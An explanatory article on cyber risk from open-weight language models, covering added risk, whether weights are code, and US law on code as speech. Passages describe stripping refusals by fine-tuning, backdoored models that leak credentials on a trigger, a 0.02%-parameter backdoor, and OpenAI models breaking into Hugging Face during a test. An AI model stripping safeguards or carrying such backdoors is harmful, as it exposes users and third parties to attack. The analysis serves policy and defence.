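# Cyber Risk from Open-Weight Language Models, and the Argument That Weights Are Dangerous Code

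## Open weights, cyberattacks and added risk

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run, copy and alter. Companies in the United States, China and France publish such models, and by 2026 the best of them handled software well enough to interest both attackers and defenders of computer systems. Governments, developers and security researchers disagree about whether each new release makes cyberattacks more frequent or more damaging. They also disagree about what a published model is, since one argument for restricting releases treats the weights as dangerous code, comparable to malicious software.

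### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes what text should follow. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, or parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. The developer then saves the weights in a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a file size of 60.8 gibibytes for the larger model, which has 116.8 billion parameters. The smaller model's file is 12.8 gibibytes, and the model can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. The programmer Simon Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026) gives a size of 1.51 terabytes for GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8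 trillion parameters but takes up only 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That works out to about four and a half bits per parameter, compared with sixteen for GLM-5.2. Either file fits on a single consumer hard drive.

The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, and users reach the model only through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. For a model to be open source in the strict sense, its developer must also publish the training data and training code, so that outsiders can inspect and repeat the training. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* gives OLMo, from the research institute AI2, as an example. People often call open-weight models "open source" too, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most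 do not qualify, because their developers withhold the data and the training pipeline. The distinction matters less for cyber risk than for science, because an attacker who wants to run or alter a model mainly needs the weights.

With a closed model, every request passes through machines that the developer or a partner controls. The developer can therefore record requests, run classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers), ban users, fix safeguards that someone has bypassed, and withdraw the model altogether. It loses these options when it publishes the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the loss as permanent, since anyone can copy the file, pass it on and run it where nobody is watching. OpenAI's model card for its own open-weight models likewise states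 that the company cannot add mitigations or revoke access after release. A developer can still publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional", meaning that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard does stay in the published weights until someone removes it. AISI reports that removal is often easy, and it is also common. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the usual search term for models with their refusals removed. That figure counts search results, so many entries may be variants of the same few models, and some may have hardly any users. But once one person shares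 an altered model, others can download it without having to alter it themselves, so the number of people able to remove refusals matters less than it might seem.

Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because using these models takes computing power and expertise. The barrier may be lower than that suggests, at least for running a model rather than retraining it. In October 2026, Meta released an open-weight version of its Muse Spark model with 816 billion parameters. The Standard's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported that it could run on two Apple desktop computers and that some companies were offering access to it over the internet. Those companies can choose to monitor their customers.

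Releasing a model's weights gives users control that the developer gives up. An organisation with its own copy of a model can keep its data in-house, adapt the model to its work, and rely on it without fear that a supplier will change or retire it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. The case for open release rests on these benefits, but the same shift in control is also the basis for concern.

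### From a flaw in software to damage

Most intrusions into computer systems involve exploiting a software flaw, deceiving a person, or both. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not intend. An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, so owners of affected systems have no fix to install.

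The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it, and during that time the fix itself can help an attacker. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, notes that a small, clean correction to a program's source amounts to a precise description of the flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The patch gap matters for open-weight models in particular because a model too weak to find a new flaw might still help someone exploit one that a published fix has revealed.

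Security specialists often divide an attack into stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, uses a seven-stage scheme that the defence company Lockheed Martin devised. In reconnaissance, the attacker learns about the target's software, network and staff. In weaponization, the attacker prepares a malicious program or file, and in delivery gets it to the target, often through a deceptive message. In exploitation, the attacker uses a vulnerability to gain access. Installation makes that access last, and command and control lets the attacker direct the compromised machine remotely. The final stage, actions on objectives, is the theft, encryption or destruction that the attack was meant to achieve. The scheme has no separate stage for moving through a network from the first compromised machine to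 more valuable ones, though this movement is much of the work of attacking a large organisation.

Language models can help at every stage of a cyberattack. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. People used models to read up on published vulnerabilities and on a target's personnel, write scripts, make fraudulent business emails more persuasive, look up administrative commands, and pick out the sensitive documents in a large store of files. These were attempts, and a competent person could do most of the listed tasks without AI, though more slowly. The record is also limited because it rests partly on what known hacking groups did with Gemini, Google's closed model. Google could see that activity because the requests came to its own servers. No developer can compile such a record for a model that people run on their own machines.

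AI help matters most at the stages of an attack that hold attackers back, which Rodriguez and colleagues call bottlenecks. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI is that it could greatly reduce the resources needed for the most demanding stages. Finding a zero-day, for instance, could take an expert months, which limited such attacks to well-funded groups. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it, and they distinguish two kinds. Capability uplift lets people carry out attacks they couldn't before. Throughput uplift lets people who could already carry out an attack do it faster and hit more targets. A model that doesn't help an expert attack one target may still help the same expert a good deal in attacking a thousand.

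How much help a model gives depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. On its own, a model only produces text. In a harness, that text can become a command that a computer runs, and the result goes back to the model as the basis for its next step. Models and harnesses are easy to separate. For example, OpenAI published basic harnesses alongside its open-weight models, and Z.ai ran many of its own tests of a later model, GLM-5.3, in Claude Code, a harness from its American competitor Anthropic. An evaluation of a model therefore usually tests it in a particular harness, and a person who has the weights can build a better harness after release.

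### Added risk

Suppose that an open-weight model can do everything a skilled intruder can do. Whether its release makes cyberattacks worse is still an open matter, because the answer depends on what attackers could do anyway. The quantity of interest is the difference between two situations:

*added risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

Expected harm here means the damage of each possible attack multiplied by its probability, summed over all attacks. The second term includes everything attackers could already use, such as older open-weight models, closed models they can access, ordinary hacking tools and their own skill. The first term includes the same things plus the new model and whatever defenders manage to do with it.

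This quantity is usually called marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for assessing it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out in six steps. The assessor specifies the threat, examines the risk that exists without open models, examines the defences that exist without them, presents evidence of the marginal risk, analyses how hard that extra risk is to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier writers had often reached different conclusions because they had covered different steps. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, took a similar approach in its 2024 report on open model weights, and included closed models among the existing technologies to compare against.

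The risk added by releasing a model depends on what attackers already have as well as on how capable the model is. If a model were released a month after attackers could first download an equally capable one, it would get the same score on any test of skill as it would have if released when they had nothing comparable, but its release might add almost no risk. It could even reduce risk if defenders made more use of the model than attackers did. A fairly modest model, however, could add a lot of risk if it removed the only bottleneck protecting a large number of badly maintained systems.

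When OpenAI prepared its open-weight models, it asked whether an attacker could retrain the larger one to reach a level of capability that the company classes as high. That question concerns the model itself. OpenAI also asked about the difference a release makes, namely whether it would significantly advance what open models could already do, but it asked this only for biology and not for cyberattacks.

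This definition raises two difficulties. First, an assessor must decide what to count as available to attackers without the release. A closed model may have the same capabilities as a new open-weight one, but if its developer admits only vetted partners and blocks dangerous requests, most attackers cannot use those capabilities, so the closed model should lower the estimate of added risk only a little. Second, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A series of releases could each add little risk but together add a great deal, and an assessor who looked at them one at a time would never record the total.

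If open-weight models reliably catch up with closed ones after some lag, withholding one open-weight model may delay harm without preventing it. Delay is still valuable. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

### The models in question

A handful of releases between August 2025 and the end of 2026 supply most of the evidence.

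| Date | Model | Developer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Open weights |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed, selected organisations only |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open weights |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open weights, 11 days after its announcement |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open weights, after a two-week delay |
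| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Closed, with tiers of access for security work |

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic judged that its Mythos Preview model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Instead of releasing the model generally, it gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic also expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers less committed to deploying them safely. By October it was offering security professionals three tiers of access to its strongest models, with fewer blocks for those who qualified. A developer that has released a model's weights can't control access to that model in this way.

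Z.ai borrowed part of that approach for GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was good at finding and exploiting flaws, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai conceded that it could not control what people did with the model afterwards. It then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, and its download page for *GLM-5.3* has since shown 410,074 downloads in a single month, 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones.

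Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every improvement to later training. A model's capabilities at release are therefore a poor guide to what it could do after further training, so an assessment of a release has to account for the changes other people will make to the weights.

How much does releasing an open-weight model add to the risk of cyberattacks, given what attackers and defenders already have? And does describing the weights as code help answer that question?

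## In what sense a file of weights is code

The claim that open weights are dangerous code rests on an analogy with ordinary software. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A model's weights determine what the model does when someone runs it.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can run them, copy them and modify them.
3. Some of what the model can then do is harmful.
4. So publishing the weights resembles publishing dangerous software.

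Commentators more often assert parts of this argument than defend all of it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* comes close to stating all three premises. It describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour, adds that people can fine-tune them for anything from a customer service bot to "an automated cyberattack", and notes that copies spread quickly after a release. On the harm, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, though they also expect defenders to benefit.

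People who want to convey the danger of open weights tend to compare them with weapons. In Sivesind's *Alert* (2026), Ram Varadarajan, who heads the security company Acalvio, called GLM-5.2 an "unrestricted, modifiable weapon". In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, Lessig, a Harvard law professor, rejected the idea that openness would make AI safer as it had made software safer. He argued that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. He was thinking of future models, and considered those of the time unlikely to pose a significant risk.

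In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) complains that exaggerated language led the public and the US government to see Claude Mythos Preview as a "cyber weapon". The passages he collected as evidence don't contain that term. The podcaster Rob Wiblin predicts a disaster if criminals or hostile states obtained the model, and Anthropic warns of severe fallout as such abilities spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came closest to comparing the model to an exploit when he wrote that it would give attackers "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits", but he was describing what the model could produce, without classifying the model itself.

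Comparing weights to weapons conveys how bad the outcome might be but does little to explain how weights work. The comparison with software is easier to test, because one can check whether weights share the known properties of programs.

### How numbers can make up a program

A neural network consists of many small units that each do a little arithmetic. A unit might have two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. It adds the inputs, subtracts 1.5, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise. The table compares this unit with one that subtracts 0.5 instead.

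| x | y | x + y − 1.5 | Output | x + y − 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

With a bias of −1.5, the unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical operation AND. With a bias of −0.5, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR. The unit follows the same procedure in both cases (add, then compare with zero), so changing that one number changes which program it carries out.

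The unit has three adjustable numbers, because it multiplies each input by 1 before adding them and the constant −1.5. Reversing the signs of all three changes the sum to −x − y + 1.5, and the unit then outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers call this operation NAND, and they can build any logic circuit from it alone. A large enough network of such units, with suitable numbers, can therefore compute anything that a fixed logic circuit can.

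A language model has vastly more units, and they pass on a range of values instead of only 0 and 1, but the ingredients are similar. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* describes a typical network as alternating between two operations, multiplying grids of numbers and replacing negative results with zero. Karpathy argued that weights are a new kind of software that nobody writes by hand. A programmer normally writes source code, which another program compiles into a binary, the file that the machine executes. With a neural network, the developer collects examples of the desired behaviour and chooses the network's general design, and training "compiles the dataset into the binary".

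Weights determine how the output depends on the input, for every input that anyone might supply. The AND unit does the same on a tiny scale, and this is why "program" is a reasonable word for weights. The word would be strained for a photograph, which is also a file of numbers that determine what appears on the screen when someone opens it, because those numbers fix only a single picture.

Running a model requires inference software, which loads the weights, converts the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds, and turns the result back into text. This software can be very short. According to Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, the source code for Meta's Llama 3 has fewer than 300 lines, not counting blank ones. PBS recounts that when Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023, it published the inference code along with the weights, and outsiders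 needed both to run the model.

In an informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares the network's design to a virtual machine, a program that runs other programs. The weights are then "in some sense a binary computer program" for that machine. The intermediate numbers the network computes correspond to the program's memory, and a single unit, or a combination of units that represents one thing, corresponds to a variable.

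On this view, the inference code is generic. The same few hundred lines can run a model that writes limericks or one that finds flaws in web browsers, provided the two share a design and differ only in their weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 differs from GLM-5.2 only in its further training, which made it better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so the two models offer close to a controlled comparison. Z.ai changed the model's behavior by changing its weights, just as changing −1.5 to −0.5 alters the behavior of a single unit, but at an enormous scale.

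The premise that weights determine behaviour therefore holds in the sense that weights determine which output follows from which input. Whether that output has any effect in the world also depends on who supplies the input and what the surrounding software does with the output.

### Running, copying and modifying

The premise that anyone who holds the weights can run, copy and modify them combines three abilities that differ a good deal in cost.

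Running a large model takes memory because the chips doing the arithmetic need quick access to all the weights. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters by Sivesind's count. (Willison's slightly higher figure gives the same result.) At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the weights occupy about 744 gigabytes. Accelerators, the specialised chips that run most large models, often have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Since 744 ÷ 80 = 9.3, the model needs at least ten of them, and in practice somewhat more, because the text it is working on also takes up memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the minimum rises to nineteen. Compressing the weights to 4 bits lowers it to five, usually with some loss of quality.

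These figures cast doubt on Sivesind's remark that anyone can run GLM-5.2 on consumer-grade hardware. A gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory would hold about 4% of the 8-bit weights. Some desktop computers have far more memory, but a model that fits in memory may still run slowly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, running GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed at a workable level would take an enormous amount of computing power.

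Nobody has to buy the hardware, though, since cloud companies rent out accelerators by the hour. Organisations with their own machines can run an open-weight model without asking anyone. Hugging Face did so in July 2026, after OpenAI models had broken into its systems during a test. It wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders, but the safeguards on closed models blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. An attacker could also run the model this way without being blocked by its developer.

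Weights are easy to copy. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 744 gigabytes takes about an hour and forty minutes, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. Copies are also hard to recall. A carmaker can recall a faulty car because it has records of its customers and they want the repair, but the developer of an open-weight model usually has no list of the people who hold it, and the model runs without contacting the developer. Taking down the original download page leaves every existing copy intact. Even a determined search could miss copies, because compressing or retraining a model produces a file that no longer matches the original byte for byte. Under a licence such as MIT's, holders also have permission to pass the model on.

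Weights spread by copying, as published exploits do, which favours comparing them to software rather than to nuclear weapons. A country that wants a second bomb has to build it from scarce material. For weights, the scarce resource is the computing power needed to run them.

People modify a model mainly by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training from the published weights instead of random ones. They collect examples of the behaviour they want, then repeatedly run them through the model, measure how far its outputs are from the examples, and adjust the weights slightly to narrow the gap. Howard estimates that more than 99% of the computation in training normally goes into the base model, so a person who starts from published weights skips nearly all of it.

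Howard's example is Qwen 2, a Chinese model with 72 billion parameters. The original model gave the Chinese government's position when asked about Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs. A fine-tuned version described Taiwan as a sovereign state whose status is in dispute, and stated that China had interned an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities. The fine-tuning took roughly 0.03% of the time spent training Qwen 2.

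That fine-tuning changed the model's responses, probably far more than its knowledge. Removing refusals is a similar operation and is cheap for the same reason. Making a model better at hacking is harder. Z.ai did it with GLM-5.3, but Z.ai is a large laboratory, and its success doesn't imply that a criminal group could do the same. The claim that "anyone can modify the weights" is therefore close to true for removing refusals, but much less true for improving a model's hacking skill.

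Developers could try to remove dangerous abilities from a model before publishing its weights, leaving less for anyone to restore. In 2024, NTIA thought this might work but warned that technical understanding of how well such methods perform was limited.

### Malicious files, tampered models and capable models

Security writing about "dangerous models" covers three different problems, and only one of them concerns what a model can do to other people's systems.

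In the simplest case, the danger lies in the file format. For years PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks, saved models with a Python tool called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which can call any Python function. Loading the file therefore means running somebody else's program, as TianPan.co's *Sign Your Weights* explains. In early 2024, researchers at the security company JFrog found more than a hundred models on Hugging Face that could execute code when loaded, one of which opened a connection to a machine the attacker controlled. Scanners catch some of these files but miss others. During 2025, JFrog and another company, Sonatype, disclosed seven ways to evade one widely used scanner.

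Unlike a pickle file, a safetensors file contains no instructions to execute, only a short text header followed by numbers. In this narrow sense, only the pickle file is code. The format doesn't affect what the model can do, because the same numbers produce the same model in either one.

A safe file can still hold a tampered model, one whose weights someone has retrained so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then misbehaves. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes two demonstrations. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide such a trigger in a small Qwen model. When the trigger appeared inside a coding tool, the model handed over a project's credentials. In a controlled experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research planted a lasting backdoor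 by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a tampered model, because the testers don't know which trigger to try. In guidance summarised by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to start by checking where a file came from. A cryptographic signature can confirm that the file a company received is the one the developer published, but not that the developer's model is sound.

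In both of these cases the victim is the person who downloads the model, who has every reason to use safe formats and check signatures. The argument about open weights and cyberattacks concerns a model that works as its developer intended and is good at attacking computer systems. The victims are then third parties, and the person who downloads the model may be the attacker. Safe formats and signatures don't reduce this risk, because a signed copy of GLM-5.3 in safetensors format is just as capable as an unsigned one in pickle. TianPan.co warns people who install model files when it calls a model an executable and likens such files to unaudited binaries from the internet. That warning doesn't support the idea that publishing a sound model is like publishing malware.

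### Objections to the analogy

Jeremy Howard, who helped to develop the training method behind modern language models, makes the fullest case that weights are inert data. He prints the first ten weights of a Llama 3 model, a row of small decimals, and says they "can't, on their own, do anything". Running the model changes little, since it produces another list of numbers. Harm becomes possible only when someone deploys the model, by which Howard means building and running a system that connects it to real inputs and lets its outputs affect something. He concludes that laws should cover deployment but not release.

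A file of weights can be code even though it is a list of numbers that does nothing until a processor executes it. A malicious program on a disk fits the same description, and no one thinks that makes it safe to hand out. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein answers a related argument, that weights are scientific data, by looking at what people do with them. He grants that weights are in a sense a compressed version of the training data, but holds that their main use is as part of the instructions a computer carries out.

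In *Politicians can’t change math*, Howard (2024) affirms the premises about behaviour and modification, writing that "When the numbers are changed, the model changes" and that no one can stop the holder of a released model from changing them. Howard infers that no developer can guarantee a released model to be harmless, and that a law demanding such a guarantee would end open release. Such a law would be like requiring a microwave manufacturer to answer for ovens that customers had rebuilt. The distinction between release and deployment therefore bears on who should be responsible for harm, but doesn't affect the likeness between weights and programs.

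A stronger objection is that a model has many uses, while an exploit has only one. An exploit also becomes less useful as owners patch the flawed software. A model that can write exploits can also repair code, translate letters and, as happened at Hugging Face, help a victim reconstruct an attack. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos gave CBS News a milder comparison, describing a model as a helper and an open-weight model as one that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

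This objection defeats the claim that weights are malware or an exploit. Malicious software does harm when it works as its author intended, and that harmful purpose is the main justification for suppressing it. A general-purpose model has no such purpose built in. Weights can still be compared to software that both intruders and security staff use, such as the tools that professional testers run against their clients' networks. This is a weaker claim, because the benefits of such tools count too, but it isn't entirely reassuring. An exploit for a Firefox flaw stops working on browsers updated to fix it, while the model that wrote the exploit can still be used to look for other flaws.

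Weights are also much harder to read than source code. Rozenshtein shows the source code of a toy model beside a sample of weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer couldn't interpret the numbers. *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, from the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, similarly argues that outsiders can investigate an open-weight model far less thoroughly than open-source software. Readability matters in American law, where courts have protected some source code as speech partly because people read it.

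Weights are hard to read, but that only makes them resemble binaries, which are also close to unreadable and are the form in which much malicious software circulates. Unlike weights, a binary normally has source code somewhere, even if its author keeps it secret. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that training goes straight to the finished parameters and that "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Researchers in Olah's field try to work backwards from the weights to something people can understand, which Olah expects to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program. For now, nobody can find the part of a model's weights that writes exploits and delete it with confidence that the rest will work as before.

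The same difficulty underlies the objection that software can be patched at its source but a model can't. Maintainers of a program can find the faulty lines, correct them and publish a new version, whereas developers of a neural network generally add more training examples, as Karpathy described in *Software 2.0*, and hope that the correction carries over to similar cases. Outsiders can do even less. According to a Lawfare article on Meta's Llama 3.2, they can tinker with the published weights, but without the training data they can't retrain the underlying model to generate new ones.

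All this separates weights from well-maintained open-source software, which is a good reason to distrust the argument that open models will become safe the way open software did. But weights are still like dangerous software, because a patch helps only people who want the flaw fixed. An attacker with a capable model or a working exploit doesn't want it fixed, and will ignore any new version that is less useful. In both cases the remedy is to fix the systems under attack.

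The remaining objection is that an attacker needs more than the weights. In April 2026, days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that using a model of that class also requires a harness that gives the model effective tools, and the computing power and software to run it. Lambert estimated that a model with 8 trillion parameters, a guess at the scale of Mythos, would need roughly a hundred Nvidia H100 accelerators, at about $10,000 a day. Far fewer people can obtain such resources than can download a file. Lambert concluded that an open release "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet", though it would strengthen the best attackers.

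Weights need expensive hardware to run, whereas ordinary malware runs on almost any computer. This difference limits the analogy but doesn't defeat it, because software that needs an expensive machine is still software. The question becomes how many attackers can afford the machine, and Lambert's estimate of a hundred accelerators quickly became outdated. That number matches the memory needed for a model with 8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up 8,000 gigabytes, or 80 gigabytes per accelerator. But GLM-5.3, which shares GLM-5.2's base model and so should be about the same size as GLM-5.2, needs roughly ten accelerators. At Lambert's price of about $100 a day for each, that comes to around $1,000 a day. By October, Lambert had concluded that GLM-5.3 crossed the capability threshold set by Mythos, a level for which the earlier estimate had assumed a very large model.

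The need for a harness is a weaker barrier, since developers publish harnesses and people can use one company's harness with another's model. An attacker also has to get the exploit to its target. Lambert gives the example of a Firefox exploit that the research group Epoch AI produced with GLM-5.3. It could take files from a person's computer only after that person opened a web page the attacker controlled.

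A few weeks before the end of October, Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed in the month or more since the GLM-5.3 weights came out. Lambert thought that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have caused more incidents and sped up existing trends, but would not have led to a sudden jump in risk. On 30 October, after a run of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, Lambert still largely stood by that judgement but was nervous about it.

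## How the law treats weights and dangerous software

Calling weights code can support legal arguments both for restricting them and for protecting their publication. Governments restrict some software because of what it can do, so they might restrict weights for the same reason. But American courts have protected some software as speech, and a developer who wants to publish weights can argue that they are code and deserve the same protection. Most of the relevant law is older than language models, and lawmakers wrote it with encryption programs, DVD players and spyware in mind.

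### Source code as speech

In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipients can read them. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and an academic paper about it. He needed the State Department's permission, which it refused for both. Bernstein sued under the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech.

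The district court ruled for Bernstein. As Rozenshtein recounts, it compared source code to mathematical and musical notation, and it extended protection to object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit also ruled for Bernstein, but more narrowly. It found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as economists use graphs, and it expressly declined to rule on object code. The government had argued that it was regulating only what the code could do, since anyone could turn it into working encryption software. The panel answered that people write source code for other people to read as well as for machines to run, and that code doesn't lose protection because it has some practical function. The panel objected to the licensing scheme because it let officials block publication in advance without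 clear standards or prompt review by a court.

That 1999 opinion has no legal force, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it on agreeing to rehear the case before a larger panel. The larger panel never ruled because the government backed down first, and Bernstein was able to post the paper and the code. Other courts have still borrowed much of the opinion's reasoning.

One of them heard the case of Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department, which had taken over these controls, required a licence for source code online but not for a printed textbook chapter that contained some. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Junger didn't win outright, because the court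 sent the case back to the trial judge. It also noted that what the code can do remains relevant when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it.

Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program called DeCSS that removed the copy protection from DVDs, and film studios sued him under a statute against distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order barring him from posting it. Because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it conveyed, the court applied a more lenient test than it would have applied to censorship of an opinion. It also pointed out that a recipe or a blueprint has no effect until someone understands it and acts on it, while a program can work at once for people who don't understand it.

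*Corley* is the closest of the three cases to the dispute over open weights, because it concerned a tool that strangers could use to do something unlawful. Even if a court accepted that weights are speech, it could uphold a restriction if the government showed that the restriction served an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and didn't burden much more speech than necessary. A ban on all open-weight models would probably burden too much speech to pass that test. A rule limited to models with proven skill at attacking computer systems would be more likely to pass.

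### Whether weights express anything

Rozenshtein wrote his essay in reply to a comment that the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla had organised for NTIA's inquiry into open weights. The signatories relied on the source-code cases to warn that export controls on publishing weights might conflict with the First Amendment. Rozenshtein reads those cases as establishing only that code *can* be speech, and he argues that a court must still ask whether its expressive role outweighs its practical one.

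Rozenshtein thinks weights clearly fail that test, because people run them and hardly anyone reads them. Weights do contain information about the model, but he doesn't think this changes the result, since every object contains information about itself. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticised the *Junger* decision on this ground. The best way to learn how a padlock works may be to take one apart, but that doesn't make selling padlocks speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also concludes that sharing weights is conduct.

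The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, takes the opposite side. In a 2026 response to US controls on two Anthropic models, EFF argued that code is still speech and that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did. Its main reason is that people need such tools to express themselves. EFF also considers export controls especially easy to abuse when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. It accepts that real cyber risks might justify limited regulation.

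EFF's account of the 1990s overstates its side's legal success, since the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn and Corley lost. Its argument about access is better, but it concerns the people who use a model and has little to do with what the weights express. Rozenshtein concedes much of the access argument. He writes that the government couldn't ban a video game, even though the game's object code isn't itself protected, and that a limit on distributing weights could likewise violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He answers that most users rely on closed models or cloud services and don't need the weights. That is true of most people, but it didn't help Hugging Face in July 2026, when closed models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. His answer fails altogether if the government cuts off access to closed models too.

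Rozenshtein's argument is weakest where he relies on weights being unreadable. Researchers can study weights with software and learn things that a written description of the model would not include. A scientist who publishes a small model so that others can check a result is communicating something. Rozenshtein can reply that the main use is what counts, and the main use of a model such as GLM-5.3 is plainly to run it. So he has the better case on whether publishing a large, capable model is speech in itself, but EFF has the better case against cutting people off from models altogether. None of the three court decisions involved weights.

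### Laws on hacking tools

Governments already have rules for software that helps people break into computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states, including the United States and Britain but not China, to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Each state applies the agreed lists through its own laws. In 2013, after reports that companies were selling spyware to repressive governments, the members added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software that is specially designed or modified to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protective measures, and that also takes or alters data or makes a program execute instructions from outside.

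Many exploits meet that definition. The members chose to control the systems and software specially designed or modified to generate, deliver or direct intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. A company therefore needs a licence to export a console for managing spyware, although the spyware on a victim's phone isn't on the list.

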